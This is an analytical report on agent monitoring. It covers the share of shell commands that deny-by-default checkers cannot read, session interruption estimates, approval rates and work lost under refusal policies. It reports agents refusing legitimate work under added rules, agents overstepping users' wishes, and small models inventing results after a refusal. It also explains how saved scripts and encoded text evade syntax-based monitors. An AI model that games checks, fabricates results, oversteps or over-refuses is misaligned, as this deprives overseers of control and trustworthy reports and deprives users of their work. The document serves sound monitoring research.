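When GPT-5.5 had typed tools in APEX-Agents, it made far fewer shell calls than with bash alone, but 97% of them used a heredoc. Multiplying the median number of shell calls per task by the share that used heredocs gives a rough estimate of six heredoc calls per task with bash alone and three with typed tools. The agent seems to have used the typed tools for simple jobs and the shell for programs.

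Coding agents usually have typed tools as well as a shell. In *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of agent sessions on GitHub, shell interaction accounts for 37.4% of tool calls. If 24% of shell calls were unreadable, they would make up about 9% of all tool calls.

Saved programs lower the figures without making the agent's actions any easier to check. With them, GPT-5.5's floor in APEX-Agents drops from 83% to 54%, and the median call across both models shrinks from 12 lines to 5. But the agent has only moved its code from the command into a file, leaving a command such as `python3 extract_text.py contract.docx`. The agents' most popular saved program in APEX-Agents was called `extract_text.py`, and they used it in 254 of the 960 runs. A call like this has no heredoc, control flow or composition, so it lowers the measured floor even though it hides the whole program. The earlier, longer calls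 at least contained the code, which a checker with a Python parser or a model reviewer could have examined.

Any count based on syntax has this weakness, and it will matter more if agents build up libraries of their own scripts.

### Why document work produces more programs

The typical shell call is quite different in the two benchmarks. In TheAgentCompany, the median call has four commands on two lines, and text utilities and web clients are common. In APEX-Agents, the median call has between one and two commands over 12 lines, most of which belong to an embedded program.

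The file formats probably explain much of the difference. Unix text tools such as `grep` and `cut` work on lines of plain text. Word documents, spreadsheets and slide decks are compressed archives, and PDFs usually compress their text too, so `grep` finds nothing useful in them. Python has libraries that open all of these formats, and a short program is the natural way to use one. The names of the programs that agents saved in APEX-Agents fit this explanation. The most common was `extract_text.py`, followed by `office_search.py`, `pdftext.py` and `xlsx_search.py`.

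The task also affects how often an agent writes commands a checker cannot read. Valuing a company requires combining figures from several sheets, and reconciling a survey requires matching records between files. Both are easy to write as a program but awkward as a chain of shell commands.

Web services need less code because most of the work happens on the server. The agent sends a request with `curl`, the service replies with structured text, and a tool such as `jq` picks out the part that matters:

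```
curl -s https://gitlab.example/api/v4/projects/7/issues | jq length
```

A checker that splits commands at pipes can read both halves of this one, but it must still assess the address. The agent needs a loop only to repeat the request for many items, which happens in perhaps a quarter to a third of calls, judging by the control-flow column.

The rate of unreadable commands in one kind of work is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another. If a company tested a strict checker on agents that update issue trackers and then used it on its finance team's agents, refusals could more than double.

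### Why two models differ on the same tasks

In APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 used a heredoc in 83% of its calls and Opus-4.8 in 17%. GPT-5.5 used logical operators in 12% of its calls and Opus-4.8 in 49%. Both had the same tasks, base prompt and tool, so the differences come from the models.

The same contrast appears in programming work. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) analysed 143,209 runs in which agents tried to fix problems in real software projects. They wrote a rule-based parser that labels each tool call by what it does, such as searching, reading, editing or testing. On the same 110 Python tasks, with the same generic harness, GPT-5.5 used inline Python programs for 69.0% of the edits that the parser recognised, compared with 4.3% for Opus 4.8.

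The share of edits made with inline Python varies by model family. In the same harness, it was 55.1% for GPT-5.4 and 72.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but never more than 7.7% for four successive Opus models, from 4.6 to 5. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from medium to the highest setting nearly doubled the number of actions it took but only increased the share from 69.0% to 72.7%.

Training is the likely cause. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, note that companies now train their models to use the tools of their own harnesses, and those harnesses differ. Opus 4.7 in Claude Code made 90.5% of its recognised file reads with typed tools, while GPT-5.5 in Codex made none of its recognised reads that way. A model that has learned to read and edit files through a shell has probably also learned to write small programs to do so, and would do the same in an office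 task. This explanation fits the figures, but none of these studies tested it.

The harness can weaken such habits. Badertdinov and Golubev found that Opus 4.7 made 24.4% of its edits by shell redirection in the generic harness but only 5.4% in Claude Code, where it made 92.4% with typed tools. GPT-5.5 changed less between the generic harness and Codex, where it still made 54.6% of its edits with inline Python. The rate of unreadable commands therefore depends on both the model and the harness. Switching to another company's model could change how many commands a checker refuses more than any improvement to the checker would.

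### Counts from programming work

The 69% is a share of edits, and only about 16% of each model's actions in the generic harness changed files. Multiplying the two shares puts edits by inline Python at roughly 11% of all actions for GPT-5.5 and under 1% for Opus 4.8. Edits by shell redirection add about 2 percentage points for GPT-5.5. These figures leave out inline programs that an agent writes to test an idea or inspect data, so GPT-5.5's full share of inline programs and redirections must be higher than 13%.

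They also depend on how accurate the parser's labels are. The researchers compared the parser with a panel of six language models on 500 sampled actions, counting a label as settled when at least five of the six agreed. The parser matched the panel on the main operation in 82.4% of settled cases and on the type of edit in 68.8%. The sample deliberately included many rare and ambiguous commands, so the parser probably does better on ordinary ones. Labelling errors of this size can't explain a gap as wide as 69% against 4%.

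Counts of combined operations look much lower in coding runs than in office work. Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, gave three models only bash and asked them to resolve 65 issues from real software projects, ten times each. The researchers split every shell step into basic operations, such as reading a file or running a program. Qwen3Coder-30B averaged 1.15 operations per step, Kimi K2.5 averaged 1.40 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.50.

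These figures don't show that coding agents write simpler commands than the agents in TheAgentCompany, which averaged four commands per call. An agent that searches a file and trims the output with `grep TODO app.py | head` has run two commands but, on the most natural reading of these categories, performed one operation. The models are also older, and in this study the weakest of the three combined commands the least.

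The breakdown allows a rough estimate of how often agents used one unreadable feature, redirection. Sonnet 4.5 wrote a whole file about 18 times per run, and a run took about 77 steps. An agent with only bash normally writes a whole file with a heredoc or another redirection, so probably up to 23% of Sonnet 4.5's steps contained one. The upper limit is about 14% for Kimi K2.5 and about 7% for Qwen3Coder-30B.

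Commands are easier to check when agents only read code. In *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026), agents explored software repositories to classify them. An agent based on Claude Sonnet averaged 14.1 commands in 10.4 steps, and one based on a Mistral model averaged 6.1 commands in 5.7 steps. They mostly used `cat`, `head`, `grep`, `ls`, `find` and `git`. Sonnet combined commands mainly with pipes, while the Mistral agent also chained them. A checker that splits pipes and recognizes these programs could read many of the commands.

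In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) ran Codex's checker on 456 read-only steps from public runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. The checker passed 73.0% of them. Li also designed a stricter checker, and two ordinary commands, `cd` and `nl`, caused most of its refusals.

The remaining 27% includes some commands that Codex could read. It could split them, but they were missing from the list of allowed programs, as `nl` (which numbers the lines of a file) was for the stricter checker. The figure also covers only steps that changed nothing, so it leaves out edits, where heredocs and inline programs are common. It is therefore not the rate of unreadable commands, but it does show that a checker can stop about a quarter of the easiest part of an agent's work, partly because some programs are missing from the allowed list.

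Few studies of coding agents count shell syntax, because the researchers want to know what the agent was trying to do. Gloaguen and colleagues, for example, had a language model read each shell command and its output, name the programs that ran and label the command's purpose. They had the advantage of seeing the output, which no checker has before the command runs.

### Counts from terminal and operations work

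The largest count of individual commands comes from more varied terminal work. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) turned questions from the programming site Stack Overflow into 15,389 tasks, including package installation, dependency conflicts and network configuration, all of which an operations agent would meet. The agent was based on the model DeepSeek-V3.2, and its only tool was a single terminal.

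The researchers divided its commands into 138,488 that observe something and 153,496 that act. The most common action was writing a file with `cat`, typically from a heredoc (29.2% of actions), followed by running Python (21.2%). Only 2.2% of actions used `sed`, which can change a few words in place, because the agent usually wrote out complete files instead.

File writing with `cat` and runs of Python made up about 27% of all commands, counting both observations and actions. Nearly two-thirds of the observations were `ls` or `cat` used for reading, which any of the vendors' checkers could approve if the arguments were plain.

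Unlike the lower bounds above, which are shares of calls, this 27% is a share of commands. The agent issued about three commands in each turn that contained any, so unless the heredocs and Python runs are heavily concentrated in the same turns, more than 27% of turns contained at least one. The figures also describe only DeepSeek-V3.2, and GPT-5.5 and Opus-4.8 differ too much on the same tasks to treat it as typical.

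None of these datasets has separate figures for remote shells, tools that manage clusters of servers, or PowerShell, Microsoft's shell for Windows administration. Each raises a problem that bash on one machine doesn't. In `ssh web1 'systemctl restart nginx'`, a checker on the agent's machine finds a program, a server name and a string, which another machine's shell will run as a command using its own files and variables. PowerShell has a different grammar, so a parser built for bash would misread it or reject it. Operations agents may well have higher unreadable rates than coding agents for these reasons, but the counts here can't confirm it.

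### Encoded text

Base64 encodes arbitrary data using only letters, digits and a few symbols. A command that contains base64 is opaque because neither a person nor a parser can read the data without decoding it first. Some monitors treat it as a warning sign. The guard in *ClawGuard* (2026), a security system for agents that use tools, flags commands that combine `base64` with a pipe, along with several other patterns, and holds the more suspicious ones until the user approves them.

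Honest agents also have reasons to use base64. Many web services encode files so they can exchange them as text. For example, GitLab, the code-hosting service in TheAgentCompany, returns a file's contents in base64 when a program requests the file through its standard interface. An agent has to decode the contents to read them, and the obvious way is to pipe the reply into `base64 -d`, a command that a rule like ClawGuard's would flag.

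How often this happens is unknown. A search of research papers found no measured rate of base64 or any other encoding in harmless agent commands. Mak and colleagues don't count encodings separately, and would count a decoding step like the one for GitLab as a pipe. Anyone with a large collection of agent runs could get a first figure by searching the commands for `base64` and checking a sample by hand. Until someone does, a developer who adds a rule that flags encoded commands can't know how many false alarms to expect.

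## How often does this stop a real working session?

The number of times a deny-by-default monitor interrupts a developer's session depends on how many tool calls the session takes, how many of those go to the shell, and what share of the shell calls the monitor can't read. Four large datasets describe session length or shell use for agents doing real work. Their figures differ a good deal, partly because they cover different people and products.

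### Whose sessions these are

*AgentLogs* covers 635,886 sessions in 40,565 public GitHub repositories, each with at least 10 stars. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent accounts for 98.8% of the recorded runs. A developer assigns it an issue or mentions it in a comment, and it works alone in a fresh sandbox on GitHub's servers. Sessions average 45.6 tool calls, and 37.4% of the 28.5 million calls are shell interaction. That category includes `read_bash`, which, judging by its name, collects output from a command already running, so the share of calls that contain a new command is probably a little lower.

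*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions in which developers mostly worked alongside their agents. The developers were early adopters working on public projects who had installed a logging tool called Entire and agreed to publish the logs. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, and about 16% came from Entire's own repository. Shell commands make up more than 45% of the two million tool calls. The dataset leaves out sessions in which the developer threw away everything the agent did, so some failed sessions are missing.

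In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) logged their own group's everyday use of Claude Code and Codex, covering 4,265 sessions by 43 developers. The median session had 25 tool calls, but a small number of very large sessions raised the mean to 101. One session in ten had at least 176 calls, and one in a hundred had at least 1,438.

The largest population also uses the shell least. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) covers a week of GitHub Copilot use in two code editors, Visual Studio and VS Code, in June 2026, with a sample of 13.5 million sessions from 3.2 million users in the United States. The median session has 13 tool calls and the mean is 44, but only 17.0% of calls run a terminal command. Copilot has typed tools for most routine jobs, and the one that opens files accounts for 35% of all calls.

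"Session" also has two meanings. In three of the datasets it is a whole conversation, but in AgentLogs it is one run of the agent after one request. This difference matters for unattended work, because the cloud agent makes an average of 45.6 tool calls between human messages, compared with 10.8 in TraceLab and 7.6 in the Copilot data. It works longest without a person nearby, so nobody is available to review an action the monitor flags.

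### From shell calls to sessions

The conversion is a multiplication:

unreadable actions per session = tool calls per session × shell share × unreadable share of shell calls

TraceLab's median session has 25 tool calls. If 45% of them go to the shell, as in SWE-chat, that is about 11 shell calls. In the benchmark runs in *Is Bash All You Need?*, at least 24% of Opus-4.8's shell calls were unreadable when it worked across web services, as were at least 83% of GPT-5.5's when it analysed documents. At those rates, the session would have at least roughly 3 or 9 unreadable actions, respectively, or about 11% or 37% of all its tool calls.

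The same calculation for the other datasets gives:

| Session | Tool calls | Shell share | Unreadable actions, 24% floor | Unreadable actions, 83% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceLab, median | 25 | 45% (from SWE-chat) | 3 | 9 |
| TraceLab, mean | 101 | 45% (from SWE-chat) | 11 | 38 |
| SWE-chat, mean | about 111 | 45% | 12 | 41 |
| AgentLogs, mean | 46 | 37% | 4 | 14 |
| Copilot in editors, median | 13 | 17% | 0.5 | 2 |
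| Copilot in editors, mean | 44 | 17% | 2 | 6 |

The rows for median sessions assume an average mix of tools, and a real session of that length could have a very different one.

All of these estimates combine floors from benchmark tasks, where bash was the agent's only tool, with session lengths from developers whose agents mostly had typed tools as well. Using the floors for agents that had both kinds of tool (19% and 97%) changes the first row from 3 and 9 to 2 and 11, so the choice of interface makes little difference.

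The kind of work matters far more. The 83% comes from work on contracts, spreadsheets and slide decks, while these four datasets are mainly programming. The lower estimate is therefore the better guide for coding sessions, though it rests on an uncertain minimum. If we count only heredocs, which are harder to miscount than loops, the minimum for Opus-4.8 drops to 10% and the 3 unreadable actions become 1.

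The floors also leave out test runners and saved scripts, which would raise them. SWE-chat gives some idea of how common these are in real work. Build tools, package managers and interpreters such as `make`, `npm` and `python` account for 5.9% of all tool calls, or about 13% of shell calls. Most of these commands run code that their text doesn't show. Their true share is probably higher, because SWE-chat seems to categorize commands by their first word, so `cd app && npm test` would count as a file operation. The 13% can't be added to the 24% because some calls will be in both groups.

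Codex users should expect more unreadable actions than the first row suggests. In TraceLab's timing records, which cover 87% of the Codex calls, about 75% of calls start a new shell command. Codex sessions also average 183 tool calls, compared with 53 for Claude Code. At that rate, an average Codex session would contain about 137 shell commands. At GPT-5.5's floor of 33% for web-service tasks, about 45 of them would be unreadable. Codex is the closest real counterpart to the bash-only benchmark runs because it does nearly everything through the shell.

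Someone could replace most of this arithmetic with a direct count. AgentLogs is free to download and includes the full text of its shell commands, a category of more than ten million calls. Running Codex's checker and GitHub's over those commands would show how often each one fails on real work. TraceLab and the Copilot data can't support this count because they don't include the commands.

### How soon the first refusal comes

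TraceLab's agents spent 2,783 hours responding to requests and made 432,510 tool calls, or about 155 calls per hour of work. If 11% of those calls were unreadable, a strict checker would fail on one every three or four minutes. At 37%, it would fail about once a minute. These times exclude the long pauses when the agent waits for its user.

For unattended work, the chance of completing a session without a refusal may matter more. If each shell call independently has a 24% chance of being unreadable, 95% of sessions with 11 shell calls contain at least one unreadable call. Clustering could lower that figure to as little as 24%, if some sessions consisted entirely of unreadable shell calls and the others had none. None of the four datasets shows how strongly unreadable commands cluster. The true figure is probably nearer to 95%, because an agent that writes loops and inline programs tends to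 do so in most of its tasks.

An average run in AgentLogs has about 17 shell calls. If refusals are independent across calls, the chance of at least one in a run of that length rises to 99%. A company that put this kind of checker in front of a cloud agent, with no sandbox as a fallback, should expect refusals in nearly every run. A refusal doesn't necessarily end the run, because the agent may be able to continue with a different command.

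The result is quite different for casual users. The median Copilot session in an editor has about two terminal commands. If each has a 24% chance of being unreadable, 58% of such sessions would finish without an unreadable command. Liu and colleagues classify about 42% of users as mostly having the agent read and search code, and another 8% as only chatting, without triggering any tools. A strict checker would rarely interrupt either group. It would most often interrupt the 11% who mainly run terminal commands and the 9% whose agents work in long loops, with a median of 20 tool calls per request. A vendor that looked only at the average over all users could easily miss this difference and conclude that its checker was unobtrusive.

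### What the products record

Three vendors have published figures on how often their agents need approval or how often they get it:

| Product and date | Share of actions needing approval | Share approved |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro, November 2026 | 15.8% of tool calls | 97.1%, by users |
| Codex, April 2026 | 7.2% of actions (illustrative) | 99.1%, by a model reviewer |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Not published | 93%, by users |
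| Claude Code, August 2026 | Not published | 97%, by users |

*Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) covers one week of interactive sessions in the command-line version of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Approval prompts appeared on 15.8% of tool calls, which would mean about four prompts in a session of 25 calls. Users had turned approvals off from the start in 13.4% of sessions, so if the 15.8% figure includes those sessions, the rate in the others was higher.

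*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), written by OpenAI's own staff, describes a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed to leave it. With manual approval, each of the 720 would have interrupted somebody. The model reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. After four refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked. OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative and warns that the ratios depend on the task and the user's sandbox settings.

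The rates for Claude Code come from two of Anthropic's own posts, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Refusals fell from 7% of prompts in the first post to 3% in the second. The figures don't show whether the agent improved, the users changed, or people started reading the prompts less carefully.

### Why a prompt rate is not an unreadable rate

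Kiro's 15.8% lies between the 11% and 37% calculated for a TraceLab session, and it would be tempting to treat it as confirmation. But the two rates count different things:

| | The user gets a prompt | The command runs without one |
|---|---|---|
| The checker can read it | `ls`, when no rule covers it | `grep -c TODO app.py`, when a rule allows it |
| The checker cannot read it | A Python script that needs the network | A Python script that stays inside the sandbox |

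A prompt rate measures the left-hand column of the table and an unreadable rate measures the bottom row, so either can be high while the other is low.

Many of Kiro's prompts fall in the top left. One Amazon employee counted 15 approval requests in a single job, for "basic things like `ls`". Kiro also asked before editing source files, which involves no shell command and has an effect anyone can see. In a later trial inside Amazon, permission rules settled about 70% of actions and left about 30% for a model to review. That is nearly twice the share of tool calls that had prompted users in the earlier sample. The people and settings differed, so neither number should be read as a property of the commands.

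Codex shows the opposite effect, because its sandbox lets unreadable commands run unexamined. Suppose 11% of the 10,000 actions in OpenAI's snapshot, or about 1,100, were unreadable. Even if all 720 actions that left the sandbox were among them, about a third of the unreadable actions would still have run unexamined. If 37% were unreadable, at least four-fifths of them would have. The real shares must be higher, since some of the 720 were surely easy to read. OpenAI describes actions that need approval as often "mundane network calls or simple python scripts", and gives `curl google.com` as an example.

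User rules also hide unreadable commands. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users allow every command that begins with `python`.

A vendor could quite easily publish the number in the bottom row by having the checker record "cannot tell" as a separate verdict, whether or not a prompt followed. None of the three vendors gives that number in these posts.

### Does approval show that a command was harmless?

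Users approved about 97% of prompts in both Kiro and Claude Code. Most of these prompts were probably false alarms that interrupted users over harmless commands, but the approval rates are poor evidence of this because people also approve commands they haven't read.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Anthropic suspects the same of its own users and notes, by contrast, that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. This shows that people push back when a question engages them. But it is weak evidence about permission prompts, because a developer can reject a safe plan for being the wrong design and rarely has a comparable reason to refuse `mkdir build`.

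Anthropic also tested directly whether people would refuse a dangerous command. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a study environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did nothing, since only the text had changed. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

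With a catch rate that low, a 97% approval rate is weak evidence of how many prompts are dangerous. Suppose users approve every harmless command and refuse 13.6% of the dangerous ones. The 3% of prompts they refuse would then all be dangerous, and dangerous prompts would make up 3% ÷ 13.6%, or about 22%, of the total. Nobody should believe that a fifth of Claude Code's prompts are dangerous, but the approval rate alone can't rule out that share or a share of zero.

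The testers had no project to lose, so real users may well be more careful, but some harmful actions still get through manual approval. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Among those that went through manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the level of deleting rows from a production database. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, the figure doesn't measure how common such harm is overall.

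A user's approval is least informative for commands that a checker can't read, because the user sees only the same text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 user reports, attributes 31 of them partly to uninformative approval prompts. One of its examples is `python3 setup.py`, where approval mostly reflects trust in the agent.

OpenAI's 99.1% is also less informative than it looks, because it measures only how often the model reviewer approved requests that users had already approved. If those users were approving out of habit, both they and the reviewer could have approved some commands that should have been blocked.

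A model reviewer provides better evidence because it doesn't get tired and catches more. Anthropic ran its reviewer on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, and it blocked 0.4% of them, or about 40. On a separate set of 52 real actions that had overstepped what the user wanted, it caught 83%. Even if every block was justified, that catch rate implies only about 48 such actions in the 10,000 calls, or 0.5%. If prompts came before about 16% of calls, as in Kiro, and those calls included all 48 actions, about 3% of prompts would be for actions that overstepped.

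That ceiling is far below 22%, which supports treating most refusals of ordinary work as false alarms. But the ceiling depends on a catch rate measured on only 52 examples, and it assumes Anthropic hadn't already removed harmful calls from the 10,000.

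## How much useful work is lost when unreadable actions are refused?

When a monitor refuses harmless commands, the agent may do its work badly, slowly or not at all. A researcher could measure this loss by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without a checker that refuses every unreadable command. No published study appears to have done this. The closest experiments removed the agent's access to the shell, locked down the machine, checked calls to typed tools before allowing them, or gave the agent cautionary rules.

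### Taking the shell away

The syntax counts in *Is Bash All You Need?* came from an experiment that also scored how well the agents did their work. Opus-4.8 and GPT-5.5 attempted every task with bash alone and again with typed tools alone. In a third arrangement, the model wrote Python programs that could loop over the typed tools and combine their results, but a restricted runtime gave those programs no other way to act. The scores give partial credit for each checkpoint or grading criterion that the agent met. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals:

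| | Typed tools alone | Restricted programs over typed tools | Bash alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Opus-4.8 | 44.9% (38.7–51.0) | 52.9% (46.8–59.1) | 69.4% (63.7–74.9) |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 45.3% (39.3–51.3) | 45.1% (39.2–51.2) | 67.1% (61.4–72.7) |
| APEX-Agents, Opus-4.8 | 41.1% (37.4–44.8) | 40.1% (36.5–43.7) | 48.5% (44.9–52.2) |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 39.8% (36.1–43.4) | 37.8% (34.2–41.5) | 44.6% (40.8–48.3) |

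In a task-by-task comparison, agents with typed tools scored 24.6 points lower than agents with bash on TheAgentCompany (95% interval 20.6 to 29.0) and 6.2 points lower on APEX-Agents (3.6 to 8.7). The first figure doesn't quite match the table because the table gives more weight to tasks that take more effort. Typed tools lowered the score by about a third on TheAgentCompany and about an eighth on APEX-Agents.

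The losses on TheAgentCompany were concentrated in certain tasks. Across 348 task-model pairs, agents did better with bash in 161, better with typed tools in 15, and equally well in 172. Opus-4.8 completely solved 50.6% of tasks with bash and 24.1% with typed tools.

Agents with typed tools also used more tokens, the units of text that vendors charge for. The smallest increase was 23%, for GPT-5.5 on TheAgentCompany. The largest was for Opus-4.8 on the same benchmark, where its token use more than tripled and its average cost per task rose from $0.37 to $1.20.

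Letting the model write restricted programs recovered little of the loss. Compared with typed tools alone, it raised scores by 3.5 points on TheAgentCompany (0.8 to 6.2) and made no clear difference on APEX-Agents (−3.9 to +0.9). The agents still scored below those with bash, by 21.2 points on TheAgentCompany and 7.7 on APEX-Agents. The lack of loops and conditions was therefore probably not the main cause of the loss. But some of the remaining gap may come from the model's unfamiliarity with the restricted programs, since companies train their best models to use bash. On TheAgentCompany, only 65% of the calls that ran these programs succeeded, compared with 92% of bash calls.

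Removing the shell lowered performance by only 6 points on APEX-Agents, against 25 on TheAgentCompany, although a simple checker fails on a much larger share of the shell calls in APEX-Agents. APEX-Agents has typed tools for documents, spreadsheets and PDFs, which can replace many of the small Python programs that agents write for the same files. TheAgentCompany includes programming tasks, and agents can use its typed tools to write a program but not to run one. Among fields, the drop was largest in software engineering and smallest in corporate law. The unreadable rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how much work is lost under a refusal policy, because the loss also depends on whether the agent has another way to do the same job.

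### How closely this resembles deny-by-default

Removing the shell restricts an agent more than a deny-by-default checker would. With a checker that splits pipes into separate commands, an agent could still search files, query a web service and filter the reply, and it could run the test suite if somebody had allowed that command by name. The agents that had only typed tools could not run any commands, so in this respect the 25 points overstate how much useful work would be lost with such a checker.

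Two other differences have the opposite effect, making the experiment understate the loss. Mak and colleagues built a catalog of 60 typed tools to suit the tasks in TheAgentCompany, so an agent without a shell could still send chat messages, update issues and read spreadsheets. Many agents behind a strict checker would have only a few tools for files. The agents in the experiment also knew from the start which tools they had. Behind a checker, an agent learns what is allowed by having actions refused, and each refusal uses up a call and may end the session.

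The comparison is therefore a proxy, and the actual loss from deny-by-default could be larger or smaller. For an agent that has both the full catalog and a checked shell, 25 and 6 points are a reasonable upper limit on the loss. It could ignore the shell and do as well as the agents with only typed tools, as long as refusals didn't waste too much of its time. An agent with only a checked shell doesn't have that option, and could lose far more than 6 points on document work, where most of its calls are unreadable.

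*Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a study of safeguards for agents, describes a test closer to ordinary use. Claude Code runs in a mode that can ask before running shell commands, with and without an allowlist of commands that the benchmark often needed: `python3`, `python`, `ls`, `cat`, `pwd`, `find` and `echo`. Because the list allows both arbitrary Python programs and plain file listings, comparing the two settings can't separate the effect of refusing unreadable commands from the effect of asking about readable ones.

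### Whether the agent has another route

Tests of operating-system restrictions give a better idea of what happens when an agent hits a limit mid-task. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Their strictest policy let the agent reach only internet domains on a fixed list of 205 entries, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. Nobody told the agents about the policy, so its restrictions appeared to them as ordinary errors, such as a refused connection.

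Every agent solved fewer tasks and cost more to run when unreadable actions were refused. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its costs rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 points, while its costs rose by 21%. Part of the loss was unavoidable because the policy made seven tasks impossible. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%.

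The researchers could predict most of this loss before running any agent by checking whether the benchmark's own solution to each task still worked under the policy. It did for 50 of the 82 tasks, and success on these barely changed (73.8% before, 71.8% after). For the other 32, the researchers had to find a different solution that obeyed the policy, and success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%.

Refusing an agent's actions can make a task much more expensive even when the agent finds another way to complete it. The researchers ran one agent 100 times under each condition on a task that involved building the CompCert compiler. It succeeded about 84% of the time with or without restrictions, but the restrictions almost tripled its median cost. On another task, they reduced the success rate from 90% to 29% and tripled the median cost. Almost all of the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building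 tools from source code or finding substitute data.

Like any sandbox, these restrictions ignore a command's text, so they allow many Python programs that a strict text checker would refuse. The 7 to 18 point loss therefore doesn't measure how much work would be lost by refusing unreadable commands. The text checker would interfere with many more harmless actions, but the agent could easily replace some of them, for example by listing file names instead of using a wildcard.

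How well the rules fit the work matters just as much for a gate on typed tools. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate that refuses any call its policy doesn't permit, and tests it with five Qwen models, most of them small. For one set of customer-service tasks, the policy had 45 rules written for the 43 tools involved. The success rate fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the gate only refused calls, and to 70.9% when it also gave the reason, a drop small enough to be chance.

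On a second benchmark, the researchers allowed the agents to read records but not to change them. Success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecoms, where those tasks rarely require changes, success stayed at about 75%.

Like the second policy, a rule against unreadable commands applies regardless of what the task needs. It is milder, though, because an agent can sometimes rewrite an unreadable command in a readable form, but has no substitute for a change that the second policy forbids.

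### Legitimate work that agents abandon

A safeguard can also make an agent give up on work that nobody wanted to stop. Dai and Wang (2026), in *AGENTGUARD*, derived 15 rules from records of coding agents' past failures and added them to the instructions of Claude Code running Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. They ran the agent on 100 tasks, three times each with the rules and three times each without.

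Each task was a series of steps in the same software project, and one of the steps was a trap. The trap might be an unsafe request, a reference to a nonexistent command or file, or an instruction too ambiguous to follow without asking. The agent was supposed to handle the trap properly and still complete the legitimate steps.

| Outcome, share of 300 runs | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
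| Completed all the legitimate work that was still possible | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Refused or abandoned legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
| Did something abnormal, such as an unsafe or out-of-scope action | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Fully successful | 21.7% | 35.0% |

Completed work fell by 7 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 3, so the fall may be due to chance. Over-refusal rose to 58 of 300 runs, an increase much too large to be due to chance. The two results are consistent if the agent would have failed to finish many of those 58 runs anyway.

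Three reviewers also judged how the rules had changed each run. In their judgment, the rules prevented an abnormal action in 129 runs, and in 29 of those (22%) the rules also led the agent to leave legitimate work unfinished. The reviewers could see which runs had the rules, which may have influenced their judgments.

These figures are better as an illustration of the problem than as a measurement of it. The rules are only text in the agent's instructions and don't block anything, so every refusal was the agent's own decision. Every task also contained a trap, so the benefits are larger than they would be in ordinary sessions, where traps are rarer. For the same reason, the study doesn't show how often the rules lead an agent to abandon entirely innocent work.

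### What agents do after a refusal

How much work a refusal loses depends largely on whether the agent can continue. Trębacz and colleagues report that, in internal use at OpenAI, Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of refusals. Its model reviewer gives a reason for each refusal, and the harness ends the run if refusals continue. They give counts only for the snapshot of 10,000 actions, in which the agent recovered from four of seven refusals. A sample that small is compatible with a true recovery rate anywhere from 18% to 90%.

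Studies of smaller models report much lower rates, but they measure different things. When refusals came without reasons, the agents that Sankar and colleagues tested completed only 34 of 620 refused actions (5.5%) after meeting the missing requirement. When refusals included reasons, they completed 48 of 526 (9.1%). Many of the refused actions broke the rules and should never have gone ahead, so the low rates partly show that the gate worked. Giving reasons also reduced pointless repetition, cutting blocked calls from 983 to 719.

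*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports that after a reviewer rejected an action, agents went on to complete the whole task between 6% and 26% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of task. These agents were weak even without rejections, succeeding in only 21.3% of episodes that had no rejection or tool error. In episodes with a rejection but no tool error, they succeeded 18.7% of the time. That success rate is about an eighth lower, a much smaller loss than the recovery rates suggest, and some of the loss may arise because harder tasks attract more rejections.

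Some agents carry on when they should stop. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) tested agents that needed data from a service that denied them access. The small model Qwen3-8B wrote a result file anyway in a third of its runs, and the larger Qwen3-32B did so in half. They had no data, so they must have invented the results. When a software layer changed how the error reached the model, the agents reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no files. Each model had only six tasks, so these rates are rough, but the wording of a refusal can matter.

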